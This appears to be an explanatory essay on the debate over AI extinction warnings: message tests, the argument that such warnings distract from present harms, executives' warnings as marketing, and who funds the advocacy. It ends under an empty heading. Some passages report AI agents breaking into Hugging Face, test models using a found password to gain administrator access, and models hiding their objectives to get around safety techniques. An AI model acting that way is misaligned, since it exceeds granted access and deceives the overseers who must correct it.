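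On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the one most likely, and the one least likely, to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. With 60 places to fill and 18 messages, each person saw each message about three times. In the simplest way of scoring such a test,

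score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

so a message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

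The method forces people to choose between messages. If they simply rated each one, many would call them all important. But the scores are relative. Each question produces one best and one worst pick, so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero, and some themes must come out negative even if every message would persuade people. The test shows that messages about jobs appeal to people more than messages about extinction, but not that the extinction messages have no effect or put people off. It also recorded what people thought would make them act, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

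With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can strongly affect the theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled the average for the mental health theme below zero, when it would otherwise have been about zero. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A campaign about jobs might therefore win every survey comparison but still get few people to attend a town hall.

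Trippenbach and colleagues specialise in reaching the public, so they have something to gain if the movement decides it needs a new way of doing that. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, one for the agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations. However, they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that laws passed because of chatbot harms, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, will also protect against catastrophe. Their low score for extinction is more believable because it counts against a message they accept.

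Their explanation for the low score is more speculative, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested it directly for AI. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. If so, people would notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but dismiss it. One counterexample they discuss is the 1983 television film "The Day After", which influenced opinion and policy on nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war. They reply that viewers already knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

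If familiarity matters that much, the result may no longer hold, because people took the test months before the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026. Repeating it with the same 18 messages would be cheap, and would show whether extinction still comes last now that people have a real incident to connect it with.

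## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Americans worry far more about deepfakes and lost privacy than about extinction, yet extinction set off the political scramble of September 2026. Many critics think this does real damage. Their complaint is the distraction argument, which has four steps when spelled out in full:

1. Attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislature sits for a fixed number of days.
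2. Extinction warnings take attention away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination.
3. When those harms get less attention, people do less about them.
4. The warnings should therefore get less room.

Step 1 is hard to deny and step 3 is plausible. Step 2 is doubtful, because a story about extinction may replace a story about football rather than one about present harms, or may make readers curious about AI in general. Step 4 also needs the extra assumption that what we lose matters more than what the warnings achieve.

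### Who makes the argument now

The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms was already common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk in public, discusses a *Nature* editorial from that year that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Jacob Coxon's resignation revived the argument.

Within a single week, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether they meant it. Either way, she wrote, such warnings are "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI is already known to cause. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

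The timing can also count against her. Opposition to data centres grew during years of extinction warnings, so the warnings can't have held it back much. The opposition doesn't seem to have collapsed afterwards either. Higdon (2026), in *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms*, accuses the industry of using fantasies to distract from weak finances and demands for regulation. The photograph with his article shows protesters at a Memphis City Council meeting on 20 October, during nationwide walkouts to "Freeze AI". A city council can't do much about superintelligence, so at least some of the protesters were probably there about a local issue.

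Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical, and accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger meant what they wrote. He wants urgent laws on fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright and deepfakes in politics. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who thinks existential claims can create a smokescreen for these dangers whether or not anyone intends it. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) makes the stronger charge that the threat of apocalypse "is used to misdirect both opposition and regulation", which implies intent.

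Ball also argues that if people describe a company's security failure as a machine's rebellion, they may forget to ask who was responsible. Many reports said that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This worry about blame is more serious than the complaint about space, since it could be true even while coverage of present harms was rising. However, California's lawsuit shows that not everyone was misled.

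### Three experiments with headlines

Few people have tried to measure whether extinction warnings distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments on 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

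Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short texts that presented AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The researchers used three kinds of rating:

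- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The existential headlines did change people's minds about existential risk. They raised AI's perceived capability of causing it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The test of the distraction argument is what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms:

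| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The figures in brackets are P-values, the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone, so the P-values here are corrected for this.

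If the headlines had distracted people, the changes would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only February's is clearly more than chance. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly misses statistical significance and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Judging from the uncorrected P-value for June, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. That range includes a slight distraction, but not one as large as May's.

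The May result may have been a fluke, or it may reflect differences between the two experiments. Half the participants in May were British, and each participant rated only one statement of each kind, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. Repeating the experiment in Britain would help show which explanation is right.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, a more cautious conclusion than their paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise said only that talking about the distant future doesn't automatically make people less alert to today's problems.

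People thought existential outcomes were less likely than immediate harms, which fits the opinion polls, but they rated the impact of both about the same. Anyone who pictured the end of humanity would probably have given it a higher score than biased software, which suggests that we shouldn't read the scores too literally.

### Worry and attention

The experiments test step 2, but only within individuals and only over a few minutes. The researchers gave participants extra reading about extinction and compared them with people who had read nothing, so nobody had to give up an article about deepfakes to read it. They therefore tested whether a new worry pushes out an old one, while the distraction argument is mainly about attention.

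People can pay less attention to a problem without worrying about it less. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened to concern about climate change when COVID-19 suddenly arrived. As attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Something similar could happen with AI. Someone who has read only about extinction for a week may tell a researcher they are as worried about fraud as ever, yet have missed the news about a bill to prevent it.

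The comparison has limits, because COVID-19 was a much bigger story than any about AI and had little to do with the climate, whereas extinction and deepfakes are both AI stories that the same reporter may cover. Still, the comparison is a reason to look beyond what people say in surveys. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines in an experiment also may not have the same effect as months of repeated coverage.

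### Searches and research papers

Up to 2024, extinction featured in only a small share of articles about AI, so it can't have pushed much else out of the news. A study posted on a forum in late 2023 looked at several other ways the warnings might distract from present harms. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics, but set out the evidence in enough detail for others to check.

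Google searches for well-known critics of AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, were generally about as common after the warnings of spring 2023 as before, or more common. The author also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other subjects. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies) in searches for existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author admitted that the model left out other likely causes, so these estimates are weak evidence either way.

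*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* judges the claims of distraction "largely unsupported", but much of its evidence comes from the forum study, so it is not independent confirmation. One of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute. The paper usefully adds that, although critics blame extinction warnings for hype and investment in AI, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings.

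*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides newer and better evidence about research. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. It counted work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems as AI safety, and work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as AI ethics. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, while their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%.

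Safety research therefore overtook ethics research without shrinking it, and most of the added share must have come from other kinds of AI research. Ethics might still have grown faster without competition from safety. At the mainstream conferences, which exclude the three devoted to ethics and society, the share of ethics research fell to 4.2% in 2025. That drop is consistent with the early stages of displacement, but a single drop could have other causes.

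Also, not all of those safety papers were research on extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 that Silva counted over the six years were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most were about how models work, how to attack them or how to train them to behave well.

Silva criticizes the safety field mainly for what it counts as harm. No safety paper names Black communities, and about 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva acknowledges that part of this gap comes from the rules for sorting papers, which put most work on social bias under ethics. She also criticizes the companies' safety frameworks. Most describe what a company will do if a model can help build weapons, hack computers or escape control. Few have a similar trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do.

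This omission may distract from present harms for longer than a week of headlines would, because staff use a framework to decide which problems can delay a product. But to show that extinction warnings caused the omission, Silva would need evidence that the companies would otherwise have made discrimination a trigger in their frameworks. Without the warnings, they might not have written frameworks at all.

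### Money and laws

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has rapidly increased its spending. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety and security of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. By comparison, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten foundations would together spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, work and education. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

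A critic could reasonably call this a bad balance, but it doesn't show that anyone moved money away from present harms. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, so if it gave less to AI safety, the money might well go to those causes. Some funding for work on present harms rose after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023.

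Laws are closer to what the critics care about, and American states have passed many on AI. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 state bills on AI in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. By July 2026, states had enacted more than 100 new AI laws in the current term, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

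These totals cover every kind of AI law, but other evidence suggests that present harms get most of the attention. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports close to 100 bills on chatbots in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. If extinction warnings dominated state legislatures' attention, we would expect the opposite pattern. However, most legislatures finished their work before September 2026, so we can't tell from their record how they would respond to a warning as visible as Coxon's.

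The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the remaining one had to cover democracy, civil rights and fairness. Because the summit had limited time, the hours spent on existential risk were unavailable for present harms. The organisers explained that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms, which is a fair reason only if those processes address them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

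### Laws that serve both

Some people think the two concerns help each other. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of extinction probabilities, came to agree. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the groups that campaign on safety and those that campaign on ethics had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

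One of his examples was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set rules on safety tests and also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, so both camps lost what they had gained from it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has lasted longer. It sets rules for AI used in hiring and requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of vital infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Regulators can use these reports to investigate both a discriminatory product and a model that escaped from a test.

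Research partly supports the idea of shared remedies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. But *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which examined 3,555 papers, found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, AI-generated disinformation might make it harder to contain a deadly pandemic.

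Efforts to address present harms and extinction risk do not always fit together. Broad laws like the EU's were already rare in the American states, and IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that they were even rarer in 2026. Legislators now prefer separate bills on chatbots, health care, employment or advanced models, and each bill needs its own sponsor and time on the legislative calendar. The remedies can also conflict. Silva cites studies in which filters meant to remove toxic language disadvantaged speakers of African American English. Removing biased material from training data may help people now, but someone worried about superintelligence may see it as a poor use of a safety budget.

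When extinction warnings and present harms compete for attention like this, it matters how large the risk of extinction is. Someone who puts it at 10% will accept some lost attention to fraud for the sake of a warning, while someone who thinks it negligible will resent losing any. The forum study concluded from this that the dispute about distraction was unimportant, and that people should argue about the size of the risks instead. That goes too far, because editors and ministers have to divide their time before anyone settles how large the risks are.

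## Company leaders who warn about their own products

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have warned for years that AI could lead to catastrophe, and both have built very valuable companies in that time. Many critics find this suspicious. A chief executive who calls his product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and customers, investors and governments may respond in ways that help him.

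### What Altman told the Senate

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Senator Richard Blumenthal read this line to him at a hearing on 16 May 2023 and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world. He did not mention extinction, though he signed the one-sentence Statement about it two weeks later.

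Altman asked the senators to create an agency that would license the most capable models, and said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous".

### Amodei calls for a slowdown

Amodei has been more willing to give a number. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. But he dislikes much of the language others use about this risk, and complained in a January 2026 essay that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 was often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also thought that the world had come much closer to real danger since then.

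Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but far less severe than human extinction.

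Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

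The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safeguards improved. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also argued that a system far beyond human understanding might be uncontrollable even if it were perfectly aligned. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction depends on AI having the wrong goals, so here Altman and Brockman went further than many of the critics who call them reckless.

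*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within days that companies could easily game it.

### Three versions of the sales-pitch argument

People who call the warnings a sales pitch may mean quite different things, and each version makes its own predictions.

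| Version | How a warning would help the company | What we should see if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Customers hear that the product is extremely powerful | Companies use danger to sell to customers |
| Investment | Investors expect such a powerful product to make a fortune | Money follows warnings, and companies that warn raise more than those that don't |
| Regulation | Governments write rules that big companies can afford and smaller rivals can't | Companies support costly rules and resist exemptions for small developers |

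None of the three requires anyone to lie. In the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real. Coxon had insisted that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it.

### Does danger sell subscriptions?

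Serazio describes customers as reasoning that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. His best evidence is a July 2026 Anthropic commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. In at least one case, then, the warning was part of the company's marketing.

Anthropic may have been selling caution more than power, however. A company that advertises its precautions also reminds people of the danger, but it wants customers to notice the precautions. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that Anthropic attracts business customers by emphasising how careful it is. She calls the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential "in some ways" the company's main selling point.

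Serazio's own research also weakens the claim that the warnings are advertising. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, and he describes others in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, more companies would presumably have tried it. Customers can also test whether a chatbot writes good emails, so they learn little about the product from a prediction of extinction. And AI is deeply unpopular, as Serazio points out, so if the warnings are advertising, they have done little to make people like the product.

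### Does fear bring in investors?

Investors are easier to impress with warnings of extinction, because they are betting on products that don't exist yet. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors. Marcus extends the accusation beyond executives. He thinks a decade of such talk, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the Pause letter, has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" with every new alarm.

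Marcus is probably right about the early years. Without the warnings, some of these companies might not exist. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took artificial general intelligence seriously, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Amodei similarly writes that he founded Anthropic to reduce the danger.

It is much harder to show that warnings still bring in money. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. Its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion more. But investors had an obvious reason to buy, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. In October 2025, Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, ridicules the warnings, became the first company worth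 $5 trillion. Investors have backed both sides of the argument, which suggests that AI's growth attracts them more than either side's predictions do.

A warning can also deter investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the public good.

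A researcher could test Marcus's claim about each new alarm by checking how markets reacted to it. Traders were already betting on Anthropic's value before the offering, and Mowshowitz reports that these markets fell about 4% when the quarterly revenue came out. If they rose in the hours after Coxon's posts on 8 September, that would be much stronger evidence for Marcus's claim than the growth of both funding and warnings over the same decade.

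### What Anthropic told its investors

Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would handle "a doozy of a risk factor". Their wording appeared on 26 October, when Anthropic published the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

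Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risks, according to Ortutay, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that this section ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Some of the contents are specific:

- Four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and read someone's personal information.
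- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
- An AI catastrophe could cost more than the entire insurance industry can cover.

Legal duty is a more ordinary explanation for this than a confession or a boast. The law requires companies to disclose the risks to an investment, and shareholders can sue if a company hides one. Anthropic's staff had talked publicly about human extinction for years, so its lawyers could hardly leave that risk out. The length of the section is therefore weak evidence of what anyone believes.

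Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tried to sound like a normal company. This counts against the investment version. If the prospect of extinction excited investors, the filing was the best place to emphasize it, yet Anthropic seems to have played it down. The founders' letter to shareholders came closest to Serazio's pitch. They wrote that AI harnesses "cognition itself" and that "anything so powerful" can do harm as well as good.

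### Rules that rivals can't afford

The regulation version is often called regulatory capture, which means that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. It depends on simple arithmetic:

burden = cost of compliance ÷ revenue

If audits and safety reports cost every AI developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $200 million in revenue would spend 25%. A large company could therefore welcome a rule that costs it money, because the rule would take a larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue.

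But most rules of this kind have exempted small companies. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, the law that replaced it, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds remove much of the advantage, although a company that is about to cross one might still suffer.

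OpenAI's record fits poorly with the theory that it called for regulation to burden smaller rivals. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but his company had lobbied European officials the year before to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. It opposed the 2024 California bill, and by 2025 Altman opposed requiring government approval at all. A company trying to burden its rivals would have supported some of these measures. OpenAI looks more like a company that favours regulation in general but opposes specific proposals, which is a reason to doubt its promises but not to suspect it of trying to hold back start-ups.

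Anthropic has supported more regulation. It wrote that the benefits of the 2024 bill, after amendments, probably outweighed the costs, and it endorsed SB 53. Critics in AI safety complain that it asks for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that Amodei wanted to begin with transparency laws even though he expected powerful AI within a year or two and governments move slowly. This is a strong objection, and nearly the opposite of accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture.

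Amodei's November proposals are much more demanding, but they include two positions that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits when they cause harm. He also backs three bills meant to limit China's access to advanced chips, so his programme would hurt Chinese competitors most. He gives a security reason for these limits, which would also be very good for business.

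### Slowing down together

A leading company may also gain if everyone slows down at once, since it keeps its lead and spends less to defend it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for the race to slow down, Anthropic was winning it and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but he argues that an industry shouldn't police itself.

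The timing does look convenient. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of his company. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about the models, and people can check it. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and his critics suspect him of wanting to protect that advantage.

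Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for chatbots sued on 18 September on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs cite the responses of Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who each agreed with Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it came out. They argue that rivals break antitrust law and give subscribers less for their money when they agree to make slower progress than competition would produce.

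Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. The court will have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer doesn't reject the extinction warning either, and said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

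The suit is weak evidence that warnings hurt the companies, though defenders of the executives can cite it. Large companies face many lawsuits, and this one has done them little harm so far. The suit also rests on the claim that the companies would benefit from slowing down together, so it can hardly show that they have nothing to gain from the warnings.

### Sincere and profitable

The best evidence that the executives mean their warnings is what they said in private or before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote his 2015 blog post before OpenAI was founded. In May of that year he told Musk in a private email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It shows worry and competitive ambition in the same paragraph, and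 both could have been real motives.

Coxon says that executives express more fear in private than in the press. If he is right, they are understating their fear in public, which makes it less likely that they are using it for marketing. The evidence for this is mainly his word, though even Marcus believes that the fear inside the companies is real.

Sacrifice is another sign of sincerity, but the clearest examples, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's, come from employees rather than executives. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. This makes greed a less likely motive, but a person who plans to give away a fortune may still want it to be as large as possible. The founders also keep control through a company they own together, which holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders,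 according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic has made some sacrifices. Nolan reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal was expensive, but it concerned how governments use AI and is little evidence of whether Amodei fears extinction. About a week before Coxon resigned, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a sacrifice more relevant to that question. The delay announced in November is more relevant still, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price four days after the announcement, so the delay doesn't seem to have worried investors.

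A harder test is whether Anthropic will give up something it considers essential. Amodei wrote in September that companies should let AI improve itself "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz interprets the filing six weeks later to mean that such self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei could reasonably answer that this is why he wants a law that binds everyone. People should then judge him by how hard he fights for that law, because Anthropic will probably hold back only as long as doing so doesn't threaten its business.

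Competition may explain why honest warnings and large profits so often go together. Suppose a hundred capable people all believed in 2015 that AI could be hugely powerful and deadly. Some decided that nobody should build it and went into other work, and few reporters call them. Others decided that they had better build it before anyone else did. They raised money from investors who shared their belief in its power, and some of them now run the leading companies. Even if all hundred were sincere, the public would hear mostly from the people whose fears were compatible with building the technology.

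## Who funds and organises the warnings and the attacks on them

Philanthropists, publicity firms and political groups, many of which don't sell AI, also spend money on the debate over AI's dangers. Some pay for research and journalism about them, while others pay to defeat politicians who want to regulate AI. Each side accuses the other of manufacturing public opinion, so both should be asked who paid, how much, whether they told the audience, and whether there is evidence or only suspicion.

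### Grants for research, staff and reporters

Much of the money behind the warnings comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, alleged that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning people against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The sum is believable, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than that to AI safety and security in 2026. But Coefficient Giving publishes its figures, which a secret campaign would be unlikely to do, and part of the money pays for technical research that few voters will ever hear about.

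Other grants put people in influential positions. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays fellows to work on technology policy in Congress and federal agencies. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had funded Horizon, and that some fellows were in offices working on AI rules. Voters who contact those offices are unlikely to learn that a charity pays the aide handling their concerns. Whoever selects the fellows can favour people who already take certain risks seriously, so the funder can have influence without giving them instructions. Still, showing that a fellowship changed a law would require finding a clause that a fellow added and another aide would have left out.

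The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism does something similar for newsrooms. It places fellows with news organisations and gives grants to reporters, and its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls this kind of reporting an "influence operation", but it begins by quoting the line under such stories that credits the center's grant, so the grant is not secret. The Dossier has a better point that most readers have never heard of the Tarbell Center. Readers would learn more if the line also named the center's donors.

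The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a more serious accusation against Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI among conservatives. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed its founding document, but The Dossier alleges that effective altruists built the group and disguised it as a popular movement, a practice known as astroturfing. The money matters directly here because a group that calls itself grassroots is making a claim about its origins, which records of its founders and donors could disprove. Those records wouldn't prove that Bannon's support was fake, and he also signed the petition against superintelligence.

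### Lessons for video makers

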